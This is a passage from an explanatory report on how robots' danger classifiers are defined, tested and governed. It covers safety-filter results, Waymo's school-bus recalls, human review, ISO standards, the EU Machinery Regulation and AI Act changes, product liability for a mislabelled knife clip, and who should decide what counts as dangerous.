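The team set ε using recordings it had kept out of training, choosing a value that nearly all familiar runs stayed below. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar dangers. In a driving test whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when the researchers raised ε by 0.3.

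They also had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three from 1,000 starting positions. The top block had to end up on the bottom one.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Version that also counts ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

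The uncertainty-aware filter had a third fewer failures than the earlier one, but it overrode the arm about five times as often and left more runs unfinished. The figures don't show how many of those overrides were unnecessary. In a kitchen, an unfamiliar object such as a new kettle would probably trigger them.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm playing Jenga, and fewer towers collapsed than with the earlier filter. They acknowledge that their method assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar situation and then meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. A toddler who wandered into the room could be both a disturbance and a distraction, which would break that assumption.

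This approach helps with gaps in the training data but not with a mistaken definition. If the recordings include many dangerous runs labelled as safe, a similar situation will match the training data and won't trigger the filter.

### When the site or the software changes

A robot that has passed its tests can become dangerous after a software update, even if its danger classifier hasn't changed. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update that included changes to how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA, Waymo deployed the update widely in mid-September 2025, and the first known incident came on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company decided on October 30 to send out a fix.

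A team that retested only the part it had changed could easily have missed this, because the prediction software might have improved on its own tests while making the cars worse around buses. The fix also needed independent checking. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA later identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

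Moving a robot to a new site changes how common each danger is. A change of season can too, since a space heater may be a danger only in winter. The robot could adjust without labels by setting its threshold at the average danger score for the new site. Barrios and Barrios tested this method on AI models. On MSSBench chat, when half the scenes were unsafe, it typically recovered 66% of the accuracy the models lost to a badly placed threshold. When one scene in ten was unsafe, it recovered 31%, and on another set of scenes it made the models slightly worse. Danger in a home is much rarer than one scene in ten, so someone will have to label examples from the new site.

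Good logs make this testing practical. Chen and colleagues' checker saved one line for each decision, with the task, step, risk score, verdict and reason, so that they could replay it later. A manufacturer would also need the software version, the threshold and the camera images. It should keep records of the actions the robot allowed, because any dangers it missed will be among them.

After an update, the team could run the new software on every past incident and near miss, on paired scenes, and on a fresh random sample from each kind of site. People from outside the labelling team should judge the sample without using the original categories. If they find no missed dangers in 300 randomly chosen allowed actions, the rate among all allowed actions is probably below 1%. This test can't rule out rare disasters, but it would soon expose a common danger that the definition had left out.

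### People as the last check

All of this relies on people noticing what the software missed, and people miss things too. Vasileva's raters watched the same short clips as the AI models, and could pause and replay them. Half a second before an accident, they called for a warning 84% of the time. They also called for a warning in 13% of the five-second stretches from clips with no hazard. Any two raters agreed about 82% of the time on whether to warn.

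Those raters did not know what any model had answered. A reviewer at a robot company, however, may see the robot's answer first and be tempted to accept it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. That would make the review much less useful, because review works best when the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's.

In two well-documented cases, however, the reviewer overruled the machine. Safety staff in Baltimore County correctly cancelled the alert about the bag of Doritos. Waymo's remote assistant wrongly let a car drive past a stopped school bus, though four human drivers had also passed the bus before the assistant answered, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

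Two cases can't show how often reviewers catch errors or go along with them, but a company could find out. It could slip recordings of known dangers into its reviewers' ordinary work, show half the reviewers a false "safe" verdict from the robot and the other half no verdict, and compare how many dangers each group catches.

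## Who may set the definition and who answers for it

No law or international standard contains a general list of what a robot must treat as dangerous. Most rules require the manufacturer to write its own list, and they regulate how it does so. A parent who notices that a robot ignores knives can complain, but the manufacturer usually decides whether to add knives to the list.

### What the standards leave to the manufacturer

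ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, sets out the basic procedure. The manufacturer defines what the machine is for and how people might misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides which risks to reduce. The manufacturer should remove hazards by design if possible, add guards or sensors if not, and warn users about any remaining risks. The standard gives examples of hazards, but the manufacturer judges which ones apply and how much risk is acceptable.

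ISO 10218 applies this procedure to industrial robots. ISO (2025) published new editions of the standard's two parts in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO treats as "an incomplete machine", and Part 2 covers the finished installation. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge can be dangerous holding a blade, so whoever installs it has to assess the risks again. For the same reason, a committee member writing in ELE Times rejects the word "cobot", a common name for robots that work beside people. In the committee's view, only an application can be collaborative.

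The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Roberta Nelson Shea chaired the working group. The biography attached to her *Warning! Explicit Content* describes her as a compliance officer at the robot maker Universal Robots. She also chaired the American robot safety committee for 23 years, so she was an obvious choice. But experts reach ISO committees through national standards bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time, which robot makers can afford more easily than the people who work next to the robots.

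Both parts of ISO 10218 exclude law enforcement and military robots from their scope, so the standard offers no guidance on deciding whether a person is a threat.

ISO 13482 fits household robots more closely. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or carry people, and requires that a robot's wrong autonomous decisions not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer can make the decisions more reliable or limit the damage a wrong one can do. The manufacturer also has to work out what counts as an unacceptable risk when a robot is near a toddler.

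Humanoids don't fit the older standards well. Cutting the power stops a conventional arm safely, but it may make a robot that balances on two legs fall on someone. ISO has therefore begun a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. In 2024, ISO and its sister body IEC also published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It describes methods and risks but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

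### The European rules on machines that learn

In the EU, the risk assessment is also a legal duty. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction changed the date from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. It also aims to protect domestic animals and property "where appropriate". Hedgehogs are not domestic animals or property, and the regulation's environmental requirements cover only a few kinds of machine. A mower could therefore satisfy these rules and still injure hedgehogs.

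For most machines, the manufacturer checks that the requirements are met. But an independent body must assess any safety function that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The assessors can't have designed, sold or advised on the machine. The manufacturer still writes the risk assessment, but the assessors can reject it if it is inadequate.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Taken literally, the term covers a classifier that keeps learning after sale but not one that the manufacturer trained and then froze, though a frozen classifier can miss a toddler just as easily. If the frozen classifier counts as an ordinary device for detecting people, the manufacturer can assess it without outside help, provided it follows an officially recognised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. This distinction seems a poor one, because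 the main difficulty with a learned classifier is that nobody can read its rule, whether or not the rule is still changing.

Robots with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and space. They must also record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data available for a year. The only stated purpose of these records is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies.

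That restriction matters in an example from *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, which Ståhl and Romani (2026) wrote for the European Trade Union Confederation. An AI system on a forklift fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Under the regulation, an inspector might be able to find out, but the driver and the safety representative, who have the most reason to ask, have no right to the records.

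Many robots also fall outside the regulation. It excludes motor vehicles, weapons, machines designed for the police or the military, and household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. It isn't clear whether a humanoid robot for the kitchen counts as a household appliance. If it does, general product safety law would still apply, but the regulation's rules on self-evolving safety functions would not.

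### What happened to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats a safety component as high-risk if the product it belongs to needs an outside safety assessment. Suppliers of high-risk systems have duties on training data, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were going to apply directly to AI in machinery, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of that regime. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

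The main dates are now these:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | National laws under the new Product Liability Directive are due; they cover products first sold or put into use after 8 December |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts; the new AI requirements for machinery must also apply by this date |

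Machinery was moved to avoid overlapping rules. The web page *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani fear it will come back weaker, and point out that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

The legal text gives some support to both. The European Union requires the Commission to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and lists the parts to carry over, including the rules on data, testing, record-keeping and serious incidents. The list omits Article 25, which requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and access it needs from them, and Article 26, which sets duties for the organisations that use such systems. The Commission may cover these another way, but the text doesn't require it to.

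The unions are also concerned about the definition of "safety component". Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the supplier states that purpose. A company could try to escape the rules by describing a person detector as a convenience feature. But the definition also covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its supplier calls it. It should therefore still cover AI-supported braking, the unions' example, unless lawmakers narrow it again.

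Until recognised standards on AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani expect this to provide some continuity, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the AI Act standards, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament keeps updated. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that the Machinery Regulation's basic requirements apply in the meantime. Manufacturers therefore have to meet them without an agreed method for showing that a learned classifier complies.

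### Correction by recall

The United States relies more on correcting the definition after something goes wrong. Federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. If a company finds a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, and it must then repair the vehicles free of charge. Waymo itself described the defect and proposed the remedy in each of its recalls over poles, school buses, floods and closed lanes.

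The advantage is that nobody has to foresee every danger, since real incidents show what the definition left out. The harm falls on the people involved in those incidents, who never agreed to help test a car. A recall also addresses the defect as the company has described it, which may be narrower than the real problem. States can sometimes act more broadly, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

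A recall also leaves open who is to blame. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company had no criminal liability. The operator, who had failed at her job but hadn't written the software's rules for jaywalkers or braking, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### One wrong label

Europe's new liability rules make it easier to claim against the companies behind a robot. Suppose a developer is training a danger classifier, and its guidelines for labelling clips list only drops and collisions as dangers. An annotator at a data supplier watches a clip of a robot arm smoothly handing a knife to a child-sized dummy and marks it "safe". The developer trains the classifier on this and similar clips, and a manufacturer builds the classifier into a robot. A nursery buys the robot in 2027, and it hands a knife to a child, who is badly cut.

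The child's family could claim compensation under national laws that implement the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). They would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

| Who | Part in the mistake | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Applied the guidelines correctly | Not a manufacturer, so not liable |
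| Data supplier | Sold the labelled clips | Unclear |
| Model developer | Wrote the guidelines and trained the classifier | Liable if the classifier made the robot defective, with some defences |
| Robot manufacturer | Built in the classifier and sold the robot | Liable for the whole robot, including the classifier |
| Nursery | Used the robot near children | Not liable unless it substantially modified the robot, but national negligence law may apply |

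The family's safest option is to sue the robot manufacturer. The manufacturer can't avoid paying by blaming its supplier, and if the developer is also liable, the family can recover the full amount from either company. The two companies can then dispute how to divide the cost. If the developer is a small firm, the manufacturer may have agreed in their contract not to recover the money from it.

The developer isn't liable if the defect comes from the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions, so this defence can depend on who chose the definition. If the manufacturer ordered a classifier for drops and collisions only, the developer could argue that it supplied what the manufacturer requested. If the developer chose those categories itself and sold the result as a general danger detector, the defence should fail. The companies' emails about the labelling guidelines could be decisive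 evidence of who chose the categories.

The data supplier's position is less certain. The directive treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the directive) that deals with developers of software, including AI. But under the same recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, "information" is not a product. A set of labelled clips looks more like information than software. The clips also never go into the robot, which contains only a model trained on them. The family could still sue the supplier for negligence under national law. The developer could sue for breach of contract if the labels were worse than promised, but in this example they were not, because the annotator followed the guidelines.

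The directive makes some allowance for how hard it is to prove a defect in a neural network. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If they refuse, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must also consider whether something designed to prevent damage failed to do so, a description that seems to fit a danger classifier well.

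A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would fail for knives and toddlers, because the test is what was known in general, not what the labelling team thought of. It might work for a danger that was new to everyone, depending on the country. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws.

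A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but it can't use this defence if the defect came from its own software update or its failure to provide an update needed for safety. If an update introduced a fault like the one that affected Waymo's cars near school buses, the robot's maker could not avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold.

Liability gives companies a reason to look for missing dangers, but it doesn't set rules for labelling a clip. Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer, requiring suitable practices for annotation and labelling, and for the assumptions behind the data. The Commission has to carry this requirement over to machinery, but it may not apply until August 2028, long after the nursery bought its robot.

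### Five candidates for the decision

Expert committees have the best claim to define danger where it can be measured, such as how hard an arm can press on a hand without injuring it. Jeff Burnstein, president of the automation trade association A3, credits "hundreds of global experts" with the new ISO 10218. A single company would struggle to match that knowledge, and a shared standard prevents firms from competing by cutting safety margins. However, experts have no special authority to decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided injury. Eight years is also a long time for a standard to take when forecasters expect shipments of humanoids to grow more than thirtyfold in two years.

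Manufacturers know their machines better than any committee. Only Waymo's engineers could have traced the school-bus problem to its cause in the software. But Waymo also judged for itself that its fix was sufficient, and the violations continued. Manufacturers' knowledge is a good reason to make them find and report dangers, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable, because they lose money when their robots stop, while other people are hurt if the robots keep going.

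AnySafe (Agrawal and colleagues) and Boston Dynamics' Spot let users decide much of what counts as dangerous. People know things about their own homes that no manufacturer could list, such as which shelf is loose or which child climbs. But a homeowner's choices also affect visitors, and an employer's choices affect workers who may be unable to object.

Ståhl and Romani want legislators to set the protections. Their strongest argument is that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Legislators also answer to voters, and they can be specific about danger. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, for example, forbids a car's software from weighing people's lives by personal characteristics when danger to human life is unavoidable. Most legislation is far vaguer. The EU's lawmakers left the AI requirements for machinery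 to the Commission, and manufacturers will look to standards bodies for the details, so much of the decision returns to the committees and companies that legislation was supposed to direct.

The people exposed to a robot have the most to lose when it fails to recognise a danger. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that organisations let the people affected by a robot's rules vote on them. Factories already do something similar when they include employees in a risk assessment. It is harder to consult the people affected by a delivery robot, which may pass thousands of strangers a day.

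Public votes on rules for AI are feasible, at least for chatbots. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution drawn from the statements with broad support. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and it showed less social bias. But researchers still merged similar statements and decided how much support a rule needed. The participants also didn't have to weigh physical risks against other goals, such as a pedestrian's safety against delivering a parcel on time.

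*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from members of the public playing an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players tended to favour people of higher social status, and spared criminals less often than dogs. The players were volunteers, not a representative sample, but the results show why a vote alone is a bad way to decide whose safety counts. Germany's rule against weighing personal characteristics would override such a majority.

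These groups can make different decisions. Legislators can set a minimum level of protection for everyone, experts can turn that level into measurements, and manufacturers can be required to report dangers their robots missed. The people exposed should have a say in how the robot weighs their safety against delay, because the engineers who set that balance face neither the danger nor the delay. Users can add the dangers that only they know about.

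### What a user may loosen

Removing a danger from a robot's definition can lead to injury, whereas adding one usually makes the robot slower or less convenient to use. The Machinery Regulation reflects this difference. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither an operator nor the robot may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, including while the robot is learning. A nursery could therefore tell its robot to stay away from the paint cupboard, but the manufacturer must prevent the nursery from teaching the robot to ignore children.

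Under ISO 10218, a key or access code can control who selects certain operating modes on an industrial robot, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. A home robot could use a similar lock, but in many homes the person with the code would also be the one bothered by false alarms.

It is reasonable to let owners loosen the definition of danger in some cases. An owner who doesn't mind scratches on an old table should be able to let the robot work faster around it, just as a warehouse owner might let Spot walk over small robots. A sensible test is whether the owner would bear all the harm. Reducing the distance the robot keeps from people fails this test, because visitors and children would bear some of the harm too.

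The Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a reason to set the limit in about the same place. If an owner carelessly loosens a setting on a defective robot and gets hurt, a court may reduce the owner's compensation because the owner was partly at fault. If a guest gets hurt instead, the owner's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, and the manufacturer can't avoid this through the terms of sale. The setting itself may be evidence of a defect, since courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a household tired of false alarms can be expected to turn the alarms off.
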